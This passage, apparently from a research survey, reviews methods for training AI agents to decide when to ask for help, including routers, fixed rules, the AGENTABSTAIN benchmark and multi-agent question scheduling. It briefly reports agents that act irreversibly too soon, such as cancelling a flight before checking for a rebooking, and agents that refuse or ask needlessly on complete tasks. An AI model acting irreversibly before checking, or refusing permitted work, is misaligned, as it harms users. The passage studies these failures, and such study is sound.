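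These results set a higher standard for training experiments. A trained model should beat the same model given good instructions and the same number of questions, which is close to a matched-rate control. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) makes this comparison on a tool-use benchmark, with equal limits for the trained and the instructed model. Training raised task success, but the main measure, declared in advance, was the number of follow-up turns. That number fell in every pooled estimate, though every margin of error included zero, so the researchers don't count the reduction as established.

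### Training the asking policy separately

Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) avoid the risk to task skill in *R2V Agent* by training in stages. Their agent uses a small language model for most steps and hands difficult ones to a large model, the teacher. They first trained the small model to imitate the teacher's successful runs, including runs they had disrupted with broken tools or missing information. They then trained it to prefer better actions over worse ones in the same situations. Finally, they froze the small model and trained a *router*, which decides at each step whether the teacher should take over.

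The router is a tiny network that estimates the probability that the small model will fail the task if it continues alone. Its 15 inputs include how uncertain the small model is about its words, how much the model's five proposed actions differ, and how a separate program, the verifier, rates those actions.

The router uses the same kind of threshold as Shaikh's system, and a similar bound limits the loss from wrong estimates. It hands over to the teacher when the estimated chance of failure exceeds the extra cost of a teacher's step divided by the cost of failure. If a step costs 1 for the small model and 50 for the teacher, and a failure costs 100, the threshold is 49%. This rule treats the teacher as infallible. The researchers also added a limit on the average loss under the worst disturbances, to rule out routers that do well on average but fail badly when tools break.

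They tested four small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on Python problems (HumanEval+), household chores described in text (TextWorld) and command-line tasks (TerminalBench). Here are the average success rates, with the teacher's share of steps in brackets:

| Method | HumanEval+ | TextWorld | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 91.9% (0%) | 64.6% (0%) | 81.1% (0%) |
| Threshold rule on uncertainty | 92.9% (0.8%) | 64.6% (0%) | 87.4% (4.1%) |
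| Hand-written rules using the verifier | 97.4% (26.6%) | 98.4% (99.9%) | 95.0% (66.0%) |
| Trained router | 94.3% (0.6%) | 98.2% (41.7%) | 93.3% (33.9%) |
| Router with hindsight | 98.6% (8.1%) | 98.6% (35.4%) | 97.8% (18.4%) |
| Teacher alone | 98.8% (100%) | 98.7% (100%) | 98.1% (100%) |

In TextWorld, the threshold rule never called the teacher, although the small model failed more than a third of the time. As in CoinRun, the agent could be confident and wrong. The trained router did far better because it combined several signals. Removing either the verifier's ratings or the uncertainty measures lowered its success rate to 62.6%, no better than the small model alone.

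The comparison doesn't include a router that hands over steps at random at the same rate, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from good timing. The training labels also limit what the router can learn. Hemadri and colleagues marked every step of a failed run as a failure, including the steps before anything had gone wrong. The router with hindsight uses the same labels and gives the teacher every step from a failed run. In TextWorld, its help rate of 35.4% is exactly the small model's failure rate. The trained router may therefore be better at recognising runs that will fail than at finding the steps that matter, much like the asking policy in Ask4Help.

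The absolute scores warrant caution for two reasons. The researchers held back 15% of the tasks for testing, which is only about 13 tasks for TerminalBench, each with several kinds of disturbance. Also, 81% is surprisingly high for small models working alone on command-line tasks that the benchmark's creators describe as hard.

Staged training doesn't make the two policies independent. In one test, the researchers added a term to the small model's training that kept its behaviour consistent under different disturbances. On TerminalBench, the teacher's share of steps fell from 35.7% to 16.3%, while success rose from 93.8% to 95.7%. Better training for the task can reduce the need to ask, but the router, like Shaikh's estimate, will probably need retraining each time the small model improves.

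#### A fixed rule for when, training for how

AHCE, a system for the video game Minecraft, divides the work differently. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) began with an agent whose planner, an ordinary language model, breaks a goal such as making a stone pickaxe into smaller steps. The agent succeeded in only about 10% of difficult tasks. Sometimes it lacked a rule of the game, such as that mining stone requires a pickaxe. At other times it lacked a strategy and wandered on the surface looking for stone when it should have dug down.

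The agent follows a fixed rule for when to ask. If it runs out of time on a step, the attempt counts as a failure, and after more than three failures in a row it calls a human expert. Wang, He and Lu trained a separate language model to question the expert and turn the replies into a plan. They used reinforcement learning on general-knowledge questions that take several pieces of information to answer. None were about Minecraft, so the model had to learn how to use a source of information without learning the game.

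AHCE reportedly increases success by 32% on tasks of normal difficulty and by nearly 70% on very difficult ones. This shows that an agent can benefit from training in *how* to ask without being trained in *when* to ask. However, the fixed rule is slow because the agent has to fail four times before it gets help, even if the first failure made it obvious that the plan could not work.

These four approaches differ in which parts they train:

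| Approach | Task skill | When to ask | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench training | From earlier training, but not protected | Trained | Trained at the same time |
| HiL-Dynamics | Unchanged | Written instructions | Written instructions |
| R2V | Trained first, then frozen | Trained afterwards | Nothing, since the teacher takes the step |
| AHCE | Unchanged | Fixed rule | Trained on other material |

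None of them trains task skill and asking jointly, with a reward for both, or measures how much learning to ask reduces task skill. R2V and AHCE rule out such a loss because the component they train to ask is separate from the model that does the task.

### Knowing when not to ask

An agent that always asks isn't much use. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when to act, using 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter or two records that disagree, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p scores p(1 − p) on average, which is at most 25%.

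The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the models scored below 50%. Some agents stopped too late for a question to help. For example, an agent asked to cancel a passenger's flight and rebook a window seat on the next one might cancel first, and only then find and report that no suitable seat existed.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that the ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks, so better task training alone is unlikely to produce it. A comparison between finished models doesn't show what happens inside one model during training, so training one skill could still affect the other.

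Pairs like these would be useful for training as well as testing. Training on both halves could teach a model not to ask needless questions about complete tasks, because it would lose reward for asking them. The HiL-Bench training tasks could not teach this.

#### How often coding agents stop to ask

Anthropic has published data on how people use Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that during complex tasks the agent stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on easier ones. A blog post from the software vendor Cosmic relays figures for the most complex goals, on which Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%.

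In HiL-Dynamics, by contrast, Claude Code with its standard settings rarely asked and solved 3% of tasks. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the usage data measure only how often the agent asks, not how many gaps it missed or whether its questions were necessary. An agent could ask in one turn out of six and still overlook most of what it doesn't know. The tasks also differ, since guessing fails on every HiL-Bench task, whereas in ordinary work a sensible guess is often good enough.

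### One person, several agents

A user who runs several coding agents at once can answer only one question at a time, so one agent's question delays the answer to another's. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two agents working for the same person. One is building a sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is writing a checkout page and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

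In their model, an agent that lacks a piece of information has three options in each period. It can search existing records, ask the person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If p is the probability that the records contain the information, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there, the chance of success after k failed searches is

q(k) = p·α·(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p·(1 − α)^k)

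With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds 30% of the time. After one failure the chance drops to 21%, after two to 14% and after three to 8%, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer. At some point asking becomes better than searching again.

The best time to ask depends on more than the agent's own uncertainty. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since it can carry on while the person answers. An agent with nothing else to do can use the time to search for the answer itself. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no method that ranks each agent's question separately is always optimal.

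One proposed rule estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a test in which language-model agents carried out purchasing tasks.

The training methods above use fixed penalties. The HiL-Bench reward, for example, subtracts 0.1 for an irrelevant question whether the user is idle or has five other agents waiting. A model trained alone on such a reward can't learn that its questions delay other agents. It would need some information about the user's workload, much as Nanavati and colleagues' mail robot had to consider how busy people were.

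OpenAI says that in Codex, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes a sensible assumption where appropriate but waits before consequential decisions. To coordinate several such agents with Wang, Liu and Wang's method, a system would need estimates of how likely each search is to succeed and how often the person is available. They assume that the system has these estimates and leave the case where it doesn't to future research.
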